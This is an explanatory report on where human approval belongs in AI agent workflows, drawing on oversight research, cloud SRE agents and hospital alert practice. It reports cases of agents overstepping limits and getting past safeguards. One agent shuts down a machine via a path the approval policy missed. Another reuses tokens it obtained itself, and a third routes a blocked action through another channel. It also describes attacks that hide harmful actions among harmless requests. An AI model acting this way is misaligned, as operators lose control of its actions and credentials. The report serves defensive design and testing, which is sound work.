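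*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720 actions.

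The snapshot shows how rarely the system interrupts people, but it doesn't measure safety, because it doesn't count harmful actions among the 713 approvals. Trębacz and colleagues tested safety with artificial cases in which an agent went too far while trying to help. Auto-review denied 90.3% of them. They warn that it "should not be treated as a guarantee of security", since testers had misled it into approving commands. They also don't present it as protection against a model that hides its intentions.

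### Where automated reviewers fail

Researchers outside the two companies have found much higher miss rates on ambiguous requests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", in settings where other people's jobs had similar names. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions that touched something the user had not authorised (81%). Of those 115, 51 were edits to files in the project folder, which never reached the classifier. The classifier allowed the other 64, out of 91 it checked.

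In Anthropic's own earlier test, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent overstepped. Ji and colleagues point out that this figure isn't comparable to theirs, because their benchmark deliberately places permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same requests in November with newer versions of three products. The reviewers approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. Stronger reviewing models did not consistently help. The main cause was that the reviewer usually had no way to know the rule being broken, since 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results.

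When each request included a sentence stating which environment, owner and component the agent could touch, the misses fell to between 8 and 26%, and the share of legitimate actions that reviewers blocked fell from between 10 and 42% to 2 or 3%. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the added sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. These sentences were complete because they came from the benchmark's answer key, and a hurried engineer's would have gaps. But adding a line for "what the agent may change" to a ticket template takes almost no effort.

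Codex's reviewer did not always follow a clear rule. In one run, it rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them anyway. Limits that must hold, such as a ban on deleting recent records, therefore belong in fixed rules or database permissions.

Neither auto mode nor auto-review can replace the stop after step 5. At step 6, auto mode's classifier would receive the ticket and the deletion command, so it could check the date in the command against the two-year restriction. It would not receive tool results, including the table sizes and growth figures, so it could not detect that the log table had stayed the same size all week. Auto-review could look that up, but its job is to decide whether the action is authorised and safe, not whether the diagnosis is right.

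### Should people review routine writes at all?

Trębacz and colleagues argue that frequent approval requests make agents less safe because frustrated users switch to full access, write rules that are far too broad, or approve commands they don't understand. One configuration file at OpenAI always allowed Codex to start another copy of Codex with its checks turned off. Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to people for review, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

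In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) agrees that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour. But he notes that auto mode still allowed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. For the payments team, that would mean a read-only login, which would prevent the wrong deletion but leave the repair to a person.

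The case for keeping people involved depends on reviewers who read what they approve. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. But it is hard to ensure that people review carefully. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a controlled study of 36 people supervising a programming agent, found that participants were often highly confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure. It attributes this partly to generic checks that could not have revealed the defects.

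Sending people fewer requests may not make them more careful either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, one group approved or refused all 18 actions of a simulated day and blocked 59.6% of the overreach. Another group saw only the ten actions that a model had passed on, including all seven that overreached, and blocked 53.9%. Eighteen actions are too few to tire anyone, so the study provides little evidence about fatigue. It does suggest that removing harmless requests preserves people's attention but doesn't make them more attentive.

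Some users have moved from approving each action to watching the agent work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that experienced users of Anthropic's agents approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. Watching can work for an hour of code edits, but it would not have helped PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds.

Much of the dispute over automated reviewers comes from comparing them with different kinds of human reviewer. An automated reviewer is far better at catching obvious dangers than someone clicking through a sixtieth prompt. Nobody has published a comparison with an operator who reads a complete request about their own database. For routine writes that are easy to reverse, an automated reviewer is the better choice, because the realistic alternative is a tired person approving prompts by habit and a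 missed problem does little harm. For an irreversible write, a person should decide, and the automated reviewer should also be able to block the action.

For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, Anthropic writes, "we still recommend reviewing Claude's actions yourself". Claude Code can enforce this for chosen tools because, according to Anthropic, no mode automatically approves a tool that matches an explicit "ask" rule. The payments team could put such a rule on the tool that deletes rows and let auto mode handle the rest.

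### Fewer and larger decisions

If too many mundane actions need review, OpenAI advises first fixing the sandbox so that they no longer do, for example by adding a scratch folder where the agent may write. The team can then send people only the decisions that need them. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, an engineer built a hook that passed each pending action to a small model. The model approved the routine 90% and sent anything sensitive to a person in Slack, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*.

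The Claude Code team sorts its own code changes in a similar way. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes a classifier that assigns each change zero, one or two human approvers, and some parts of the code always require one. From June to September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. The team watches reverts and incidents because a rise would mean it had only moved human time from reviewing to repairing. However, a code change is much easier to revert than a deletion, so these results don't justify lighter review of steps that could delete data.

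Grouping similar actions into one request is another way to ask less often. If the agent wants to clear the same kind of temporary file on twelve servers, one request can list all twelve. The actions should have the same reason and be reversible in the same way, and the operator should be able to refuse any one of them. The deletion, the restart and the ticket closure shouldn't be grouped, because their consequences differ and a single "yes" would cover all three. If the agent deletes the log rows in batches, though, one request should cover the total.

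An attacker can also hide a harmful action in a group of actions. Google DeepMind expects attacks that tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The runtime should therefore build the reviewer's list from the stored actions and put any that differ from the rest at the top.

### Narrow standing permissions

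A standing permission lets a specified kind of action run without a new request each time. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two examples from the company's own rules. One allows Codex to view and list code changes on GitHub, and the other allows the "get", "describe" and "logs" commands of kubectl, a program for managing groups of servers. Both rules are for inspection only, but kubectl's "get" can fetch stored passwords if the login permits it, so a team that copies the kubectl rule should check what the login can read.

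Broad rules are much riskier. A rule that allows every command starting with "python" allows anything a script can do. Trębacz and colleagues found such rules among a sizeable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI. Auto mode suspends such rules while it runs, so the classifier still receives the commands.

Individual users aren't necessarily good at writing these permissions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, the 35 people who wrote rules in advance chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. Most decisions therefore came back to them later. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, 133 had their explicit approval and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. The payments team should write its standing permissions together, in daylight, and give each one a limit:

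| Standing permission | Limit | Needs a new request |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the database disk | Once per incident, to at most 800 GB | A second enlargement |
| Restart the payments service | Once per incident, while payments are failing and the disk has free space | Any other restart |
| Delete the agent's temporary files | One named folder | Anything outside that folder |

Each permission should also expire, perhaps after a month, unless someone renews it, so that a forgotten one doesn't stay in force.

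### A second approver

For the most serious actions, a team can require two people to approve. If each catches half of the harmful requests and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 75%. In the earlier example of a $50,000 loss with a 2% chance of error, the second person prevents another $250 of expected loss per request, far more than three minutes of an engineer's time costs. If the loss were $200, the second person would prevent only $1, less than the cost of that time.

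The 75% figure is optimistic because two people who read the same misleading screen will often make the same mistake. The second approver should answer before seeing the first one's decision and should check something different, such as whether a sample of the copied rows can be restored. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also recommends that the person overseeing an action not benefit from its approval. During an outage, the on-call payments engineer badly wants payments working again, so a database administrator from another team is a better second approver than a colleague on the same call.

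Software can enforce the number of approvers. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a GitHub check whose policy file sets how many people must approve a change to each part of a project and where Claude may approve changes. If several rules apply, the strictest one counts. For actions on a live database, the executor can similarly block a deletion until its approval record contains two names.

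Waking two people doubles the chance that one of them doesn't answer, so in the disk incident the team should require the administrator's approval only if the rows have no complete copy outside the database.

### Limits on requests per operator

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what happens when a reviewer gets tired. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes for the first *C* requests. After that, the chance of a correct decision falls by two percentage points with each request, down to a minimum of 20%:

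*reliability*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

Here *n* is the number of requests so far. A model scored 125 actions for risk, and Turan varied how many of them went to the reviewer.

| Requests before the reviewer tires (*C*) | Share of actions sent, at the safest setting | Dangerous actions that got through | The same, if every action was sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
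| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the simulation, sending every action to the reviewer was always worse than sending about two thirds of them. This follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and Turan chose how their performance declines instead of measuring it. The actions were also unusually difficult to judge, which is why so many dangerous ones got through even at the safest setting. The simulation is best read as a warning that each needless request can make the reviewer's answer to a later one less reliable.

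An attacker could exploit the same effect by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In the simulation, with *C* at 25 and 88% of harmless actions going to the reviewer, an attack hidden among 50 harmless actions had a 40% chance of approval. When only 26% went to the reviewer, the attack always failed until there were about 100 harmless actions. An agent stuck in a loop could also flood an operator with requests, even without an attacker.

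A limit on requests per operator guards against both. If each incident has three stops, ten incidents in a shift produce 30 requests. With a limit of 15, an operator would handle five incidents before the next person took over. No study has established the right number, but Anthropic's testers were already blocking far less after 50 prompts, so a sensible limit is probably well below that. If an operator reaches the limit and nobody else is available, pending actions should wait or expire. If they went through automatically, flooding the operator with requests could get an action approved.

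A nightly limit does not address habits that build up over months, as may have happened among the code reviewers. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person look at long runs of approvals. A long run may be justified if every request was harmless, so the second person has to reread some of the requests instead of just counting the approvals. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds that people should regularly do the underlying task without AI. An operator who still sometimes investigates a full disk by hand is more likely to ask which table has grown.

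## How cloud operations and hospitals separate diagnosis from intervention

Cloud companies and hospitals have already faced the payments team's problem. Google and Microsoft run agents that investigate faults in live cloud services and repair some of them. New Relic, which sells monitoring software, offers an agent that investigates but changes nothing. Hospitals have separated diagnosis from treatment for much longer. Software may suggest a drug, but a clinician has to order it.

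### What the cloud agents may do unasked

| Agent | Runs without asking | Who approves the rest | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI Operator | Investigations, and repairs in minor incidents | A reliability engineer | The agent's own identity, with access granted on demand |
| Azure SRE Agent, Review mode | Reads, and actions outside Azure such as sending email | An administrator of the agent | The agent's own identity or, temporarily, the administrator's |
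| Azure SRE Agent, Autonomous mode | Reads and most writes | Nobody, unless the agent lacks permission | The same |
| New Relic's Autopilot | Investigations | Nobody, since an engineer makes every change | The agent's own read-only identity |

*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes five levels of autonomy for agents at Google that do site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping services running. At L0, people investigate and make any changes. At L1, the agent investigates, but a person makes any change. At L2, the agent can make the change, but only after a person approves it. At L3, it acts alone in specific, well-defined situations. At L4, it manages a whole incident by itself.

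AI Operator, which responds first to alerts, works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. If it can't find the cause, it passes the incident and its notes to an engineer.

AI Operator sends its change requests to a separate system called Actus instead of running the changes itself. Actus does the work of both the interceptor and the executor in the disk incident. It does a dry run, checks that the action relates to an open incident, looks for other changes under way and assesses the current risk. Taking one group of servers out of service, for example, may be safe on a quiet night but dangerous when the region is at peak load. If the risk is too high, Actus turns an L3 request into an L2 request and asks an engineer. Engineers also have a "Red Button" that can pause all agent actions in progress or withdraw L3 permission everywhere.

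AI Operator has handled thousands of incidents, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not report how often its repairs were wrong. Their paper is therefore better evidence of how Google designed the limits than of how well those limits work.

Microsoft sells Azure SRE Agent to cloud customers and also runs it in its own services. At the product's general release, Microsoft had more than 1,300 of these agents in use internally and said they had mitigated over 35,000 incidents, but again did not report how many mistakes they had made. Microsoft's *Run modes* describes two settings. In Review mode, the agent proposes a change to Azure and an administrator selects Approve or Deny. In Autonomous mode, the agent makes the change and reports it afterwards. According to Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, read commands need no approval, and the agent will not run delete commands.

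A new agent starts in Review mode, but a new incident response plan starts in Autonomous mode, and the plan's setting takes precedence. A team that keeps both defaults could get unapproved changes during an outage.

New Relic set a stricter limit by introducing its agent in preview with no ability to change production systems. The company argued that general-purpose AI lacks information about which team owns a service, what depends on it and how much risk is acceptable, and that misleading help in production is worse than none. New Relic's *Use SRE Agent* adds that an agent may start an action that its reasoning supports but the user didn't want. The product is now called Autopilot, but New Relic still has a person review and carry out every recommendation. In the disk incident, such an agent would stop after step 5.

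### Whose credentials the agents use

Google gives each agent its own identity, so the agent can't use the standing access of the developer who built it. At Amazon, by contrast, Kiro reportedly had the same permissions as the engineer.

Azure SRE Agent also has its own identity. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* describes two levels of access, Reader and Privileged. Even in Autonomous mode, a Reader agent must ask an administrator for temporary use of their permissions before it can restart a service. This gives a team that overlooked the default a second safeguard. But one grant of permission can cover several actions, because in a deep investigation the agent reuses the administrator's credentials until the task ends, according to Microsoft.

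A Reader agent can also acknowledge and close monitoring alerts without asking, because every agent receives a role that allows it. In an example from Microsoft, a paging service reports high memory use at 3:47 a.m., and an agent in Review mode acknowledges the incident "while you sleep", investigates and proposes a restart. Once the alert is acknowledged, the restart could wait until morning unless the approval request wakes somebody.

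The Approve and Deny buttons don't cover emails or chat messages, so a team that wants a stop there has to write its own rules. Under Microsoft's *Tool access policies*, an administrator can set a tool to "allow", "ask" or "deny". In Autonomous mode, the software approves an "ask" automatically, whereas Claude Code's "ask" rules apply in every mode. Any user can also add an "allow" rule to a single conversation, which lets a matching tool run without approval even in Review mode. Only administrators may approve an individual action, so a team should test whether other users can bypass them by adding an "allow" rule. An administrator's "deny" rule would prevent this.

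New Relic's agent has a non-human identity with read-only access to the accounts the customer selects. Read-only access can still expose data. New Relic warns that anyone allowed to use the agent can see its analysis, including analysis of accounts they can't open themselves.

### How a suggestion becomes an order in a hospital

In a hospital, the equivalent of a pending action is an unsigned order. Suppose a program reads a patient's record and suggests an antibiotic for pneumonia. Depending on the system, either the program fills in the drug, dose and schedule, or the clinician does so from a prepared list. A clinician licensed to prescribe then edits, signs or discards the draft. A pharmacist usually reviews the signed order, and a nurse checks the patient and the dose before giving the drug.

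The ordering system checks the draft as the clinician enters it, typically against the patient's recorded allergies and other medicines, and displays an alert if it finds a conflict. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* explains that alerts about drug interactions describe the interaction and its possible harm, and often include advice to monitor the patient, change the dose or stop a drug. In some systems, the order can't proceed until the clinician either accepts the alert or selects a reason for overriding it.

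An override therefore resembles an operator choosing "approve anyway" after an automated reviewer has blocked an action. The override may be correct, because the alert may be wrong.

### How often clinicians override alerts

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) analysed records of the allergy alerts that prescribers received in 2023 at a 1,306-bed hospital in Alabama. Prescribers overrode 100,418 of 101,492 alerts (98.9%), including 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening.

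Many of these overrides were probably right. Only 9.7% of the alerts concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest concerned related drugs. In 52% of alerts, the patient had already received the drug at least once since the allergy was recorded, and presumably tolerated it. But physicians at the hospital told the researchers they expect false alerts and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default. If the payments team adds a "reason" box to its approval screen, it should not treat the answers as proof that the approver thought about the request.

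*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts. Its meta-analysis found an override rate of 79.8% (95% interval 73.0% to 86.7%). The share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, which is too wide to show whether overriding is usually a mistake. Only five of the studies examined patient outcomes.

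The number of alerts is part of the problem, just as too many permission prompts are for software developers. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large health system where alerts interrupted inpatient staff 53,106 times a month and took up about 71 hours. That averages less than five seconds per alert, which is enough time to dismiss a warning but hardly enough to check it against the patient's record.

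Clinicians respond differently to alerts that tell them something new. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings from 2020 to 2024 that a patient's genes affect how their body breaks down certain painkillers. Prescribers overrode 882 of them (37%). They overrode 60% of the warnings for patients who had taken such a painkiller before, which implies they overrode about 4% of the rest. They seem to have considered the patient's history rather than overriding every warning automatically.

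A narrow alert can also change what clinicians prescribe. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* compares prescriptions for acute bacterial sinusitis before and after a clinic system began showing an alert. The share of patients who received the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30%. Supportive care barely changed, so a general improvement in treatment is less likely to explain the increase, but a study without random assignment can't rule out other causes. Clinicians bypassed the alert only 58 of the 3,037 times it appeared. Yet 70% of patients didn't get the best antibiotic treatment, so a team can't judge a stop by its bypass rate alone.

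Some overrides are requests for better evidence. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts (59.6%) about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. The most common reason, given 283 times, was that they would measure the blood pressure again. An operator who refuses the deletion and asks for this week's growth figures is similarly seeking better evidence.

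### What the law requires of human review

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision support software from being classed as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that law. Software that analyses medical images fails the first criterion, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the fourth requires that the software be intended to let healthcare professionals "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that professionals do not rely primarily on the software.

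The current guidance, dated 6 January 2026, replaced a September 2022 version. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* describes it as final but non-binding, although the criteria are law. Software that fails them isn't illegal, but the FDA can regulate it as a device. The agency has eased enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Time-critical use can still bring software under FDA oversight, as JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* explains. This makes sense because a clinician with two minutes to act has little chance to review the basis for a recommendation.

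The fourth criterion concerns what the software is designed to let clinicians do, not whether they do it, so a clinician who signs without reading does not turn the software into a device. The growth figures and the dry run in a good approval request serve the same purpose as the "basis" in the FDA's test.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exemptions, such as in law enforcement.

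Article 14 is not yet enforceable against these systems. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk uses, including critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. The obligations for AI in products such as medical devices now start on 2 August 2028.

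An agent that acts as a safety component in a cloud provider's data centres might count as high-risk under the critical infrastructure category, but one that repairs a single company's payments database probably would not. Neither the FDA guidance nor Article 14 specifies where the payments team should put its confirmation points.

### Why the two fields stop in different places

A drug order usually passes through several people before it reaches the patient, so a pharmacist may question a bad dose or a nurse may notice an allergy bracelet. When an agent with write access to a database sends a request, nobody checks it afterward, and at PocketOS the data was gone nine seconds after one request. A cloud mistake can also affect every customer at once, whereas a mistaken drug order usually affects one patient. Cloud operators therefore need a stronger check before an action runs than hospitals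 do.

On the other hand, many cloud changes, such as stopping a machine, are easier to undo than injecting a drug, which nobody can take back even if an antidote exists. But Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that when AI-written changes go out in rapid succession, rolling a service back may also remove security fixes released in the meantime.

The fields also differ in who answers for a mistake. A clinician who signs an order is personally responsible for it and can lose their licence. Most cloud engineers are not licensed, so the company has to decide who may approve what. In an example from Microsoft's *Security context*, a junior engineer asks for a fix and the agent drafts it, but an administrator has to approve it before the agent can run it. Licensing gives clinicians a strong reason to be careful, but it did not prevent physicians in Alabama from picking default reasons.

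### When waiting does the harm

The strongest objection to a mandatory stop is that people can be harmed while the workflow waits. Failed payments cost money every minute, and a patient with a severe allergic reaction may die before a doctor answers the phone. Google gives its alert-enrichment agents only about two minutes because any delay in mitigation is harmful. Engineers at Microsoft argue that if every meaningful action needs approval, a person is still operating the system "one click at a time".

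An agent can save time without the power to act. In A/B tests at Google, a feature that only suggests a likely cause reduced the average time to mitigate an incident by 10%. Papapanagiotou and colleagues also report a reduction of about 44% for incidents covered by dashboards that gather the evidence automatically. Engineers can start repairs from those dashboards, so diagnosis may not account for the whole 44%.

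Faster diagnosis doesn't help when the repair is obvious and nobody is awake to approve it. In the disk incident, a possible loss of $50,000 justified waiting almost 28 minutes. If a mistaken restart costs only $900 and the other figures stay the same, stopping for approval prevents an average loss of $50, which justifies waiting only 30 seconds, and no on-call engineer answers that quickly.

Hospitals use standing orders to authorise treatments before an emergency happens. If a hospital has such an order for severe allergic reactions, a nurse who recognises one can give a fixed dose of adrenaline without first calling a doctor. Under US Medicare rules, the medical staff and the heads of nursing and pharmacy have to approve standing orders in advance and review them regularly, and a responsible practitioner has to sign the order promptly after it is used. The order specifies the condition,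 the drug and the dose, so the nurse decides only whether the patient meets the condition.

Google's L3 repairs and the payments team's standing permissions work in a similar way. Both are safest for narrow, reversible actions, but reversibility isn't strictly necessary. Hospitals allow adrenaline injections, which can't be reversed, because an unnecessary injection is usually much less dangerous than a late one. The same reasoning supports the team's standing permission to enlarge the disk, but not one to delete the rows, because deleting them isn't urgent once the disk is larger.

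Advance authorisation fails if the agent decides whether the conditions hold. Engineers at Microsoft describe an agent that had instructions to shut down virtual machines after five safety checks. In one run, the logging service became unavailable after the third check. The agent relied on a case in its memory in which a shutdown had been safe, and shut the machine down anyway, through a path that the approval policy did not cover. This could easily happen during an outage, because monitoring often fails along with the service it monitors. Software outside the agent should therefore test each condition and treat a missing result as a failure. Microsoft's engineers are building a guard that scores the operation, its target and the evidence, and sends the action to a person if the evidence is insufficient.

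This brings back some of the delay. Actus also goes back to requiring human approval when production looks abnormal, which is when waiting may do the most harm. Google doesn't publish how often this happens. Accepting the delay still seems right for unfamiliar failures, because an agent is most likely to misdiagnose those. Hospitals similarly write standing orders for emergencies that a nurse can recognise, and call a doctor for the rest.

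The payments team can set a different fallback for each action. If the monitoring system goes down during the incident, the one permitted disk enlargement can still go ahead, since a mistake would do little harm. The restart should wait for the operator, because without current figures nobody can tell whether payments are failing or whether a restart would interrupt the ones that still work.

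## Testing the boundary and deciding when to relax it

A team can run an agent for months without learning whether its confirmation points work, because a well-behaved agent rarely attempts a write that the interceptor has to stop. Anyone evaluating the workflow should therefore cause failures on purpose. In most tests, a script rather than the model should issue the tool calls, so that the result doesn't depend on what the model happens to try.

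### Testing every path to a write

The tester first lists every way to make each change. It is best to start from the target, for example by finding out which logins can delete rows from the log table and where their passwords are stored. A list that starts from the agent's tools can miss routes that nobody intended. Microsoft found that when an action was blocked in one tool, its agent could still carry it out through another execution channel, which bypassed the checks. For the log rows, the list would include the database tool, the shell, any script the agent writes, the cloud provider's command for deleting the whole volume, and any other agent that would use one of these on request.

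The tester then runs these tests:

| Test | Pass in the logs | Failure in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Issue each write without approval | The interceptor records a pending action, and the target records no write | The target records the write |
| Attempt each write with the diagnostic login, bypassing the interceptor | "Permission denied" | Any other reply |
| Ask only for a diagnosis | The target records only reads, and its state is the same afterwards | Any change, even a helpful one |
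| Let a request expire, then approve it | EXPIRED, with no run after the late answer | A run, or a status that changes to APPROVED |
| Alter the command after approval | NOT RUN, because the hashes differ | A run of the altered command |
| Restart the runtime while a request waits | The same request is still pending, and runs once if approved | The write runs without an answer, or runs twice |
| Switch off the monitoring before a write that has standing permission | The request goes to the operator | A run without current figures |

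A failed test makes a real change, so the team should run most of these tests on a copy of the production system. They should repeat the second test in production, because a copy often has different permissions. In PostgreSQL, DELETE FROM old_log WHERE false matches no rows but still requires permission to delete. If the database returns "DELETE 0", no rows were deleted, but the agent's login has permission to delete them. Before running the command, the tester should check that the table has no trigger that runs on every delete statement.

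An agent may also obtain a new login. In an early test at Microsoft, when the agent's short-lived GitHub token expired, the agent worked out the login procedure from its own source code, prompted a researcher to complete it, and saved the new tokens for reuse. The tester should let the diagnostic credential expire during an investigation and check that the agent can't replace it.

For the diagnosis test, the tester records the row counts, disk size, last restart and ticket status before and after. Some questions should invite a repair, such as "can we fix this?" *ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti et al., 2026) uses a similar check for agents that configure networks. Each task lists conditions that existing services must keep meeting, so a run that completes its task still fails if it violates one of them. If the agent attempts a write and the interceptor holds it, the boundary has passed the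 test. The team should still count the attempt, since each one may become a request to an operator.

The alteration test needs three versions: a different date in the command, a different target database, and a changed fact such as the disk size. Comparing hashes would catch the first two only if the team had included the target in the hash, and catching the third requires a separate check. The restart test also needs three versions, because the runtime can stop while the request is pending, after the approval, or after the write but before the ledger entry. The last case is the most likely to cause a second write.

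The tester also has to confirm that an approved write runs, because an executor that never runs anything would pass almost every test in the table. It is just as important to check that the write appears in the target's log. With its default settings, PostgreSQL logs statements it refuses but not ones that succeed, so a forbidden write that succeeded could leave a cleaner log than one the database refused.

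Finally, the payments team should log the number of the approval record with each database write, so that anyone can trace the write back to the decision that allowed it. The team can add this number to the sample audit record in *7 Essential Guardrails for Building AI SRE Agents* (Meesala, 2026), which contains the incident, session, tool, input, time and a hash of the output.

### Measuring the workflow and its operators

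Five measures cover both the boundary and the people who operate it:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Unapproved writes | Writes in the target's log − writes that match a valid approval record or standing permission |
| Unsafe approval rate | Harmful requests approved ÷ harmful requests answered |
| Legitimate approval rate | Legitimate requests approved ÷ legitimate requests answered |
| Decision time | Time of the answer − time the operator opened the request |
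| Requests per operator | Requests in a shift ÷ operators on that shift |

The number of unapproved writes should be zero. The team has to count them from the target's log, because a write that bypasses the interceptor doesn't appear in the interceptor's records. The team should count expired requests separately and record how long each request waited before anyone opened it, since payments may be failing in the meantime. When requests exceed an operator's limit, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or bringing in more reviewers.

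The overall approval rate is missing from the table because it says little about safety or negligence. If *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *u* the unsafe approval rate and *g* the legitimate approval rate, then:

*approval rate* = *h* × *u* + (1 − *h*) × *g*

Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful. One operator approves 1 harmful request and 970 legitimate ones, while another approves all 10 harmful requests and 961 legitimate ones. Both have an overall approval rate of 97.1%, but their unsafe approval rates are 10% and 100%. When harmful requests are rare, even a large change in the unsafe approval rate barely affects the overall approval rate.

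The volume of reviewed work is no more informative. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a report that an agent system at Stripe, a payments company, produces more than 1,300 human-reviewed code changes a week. It notes that the figure does not show how closely anyone reviewed the changes or whether the reviews altered any decision.

Decision times can be a sign that reviewers have stopped reading. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the actions become more complex. But operators also get faster with practice, so a short decision time does not prove inattention.

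Planted requests measure attention more directly. The team writes a request with a known fault, such as a deletion that breaks the ticket's two-year limit, and puts it among the real ones. It looks like any other request, but approving it does nothing because it has no pending action. Immediately after deciding, the operator sees on screen that the request was a test. A planted request should not arrive during a real outage, when it would delay the repair.

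Writing the fault in advance also settles which answer is right, which is hard to do with ordinary requests. Turan had a language model judge 125 agent actions in the role of different reviewers, and it called 45 safe as a cautious reviewer and 87 as a pragmatic one. Reid and colleagues suggest also reusing real near misses. People first judge each case with plenty of time, and the team then compares their answers with what operators catch under a normal workload.

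The results are rough unless the team plants many requests. If operators refuse 18 out of 20, the estimated unsafe approval rate is 10%, but the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 32%. A sample of that size can reveal a serious problem in the team but can't be used to rank its members. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may start trying to score well on the measure instead of reviewing well. It suggests using a missed fault to trigger a break, a rotation or retraining. Operators who expect tests may also read more carefully, so the measured rate may no longer hold if the team stops testing.

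### What a run of clean trials proves

The permission tests need little repetition, because a database with the same permissions refuses the same command every time. An agent's proposals vary from run to run, so the team has to work out how much a clean record proves. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

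(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Clean trials | Exact upper bound | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Three hundred clean trials therefore support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, while 30 support only a claim that it is below 10%. Even at 1%, a team with 200 incidents a year could have two failures in that time. A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the team would need about 475 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%.

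Small tests are common. Bracciale and colleagues recommend using this rule to decide how many runs a test needs, but their own pilot had only 4 to 20 runs for each way of controlling the network. They found no damage to existing services in any run. By the exact formula, four runs without damage are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%.

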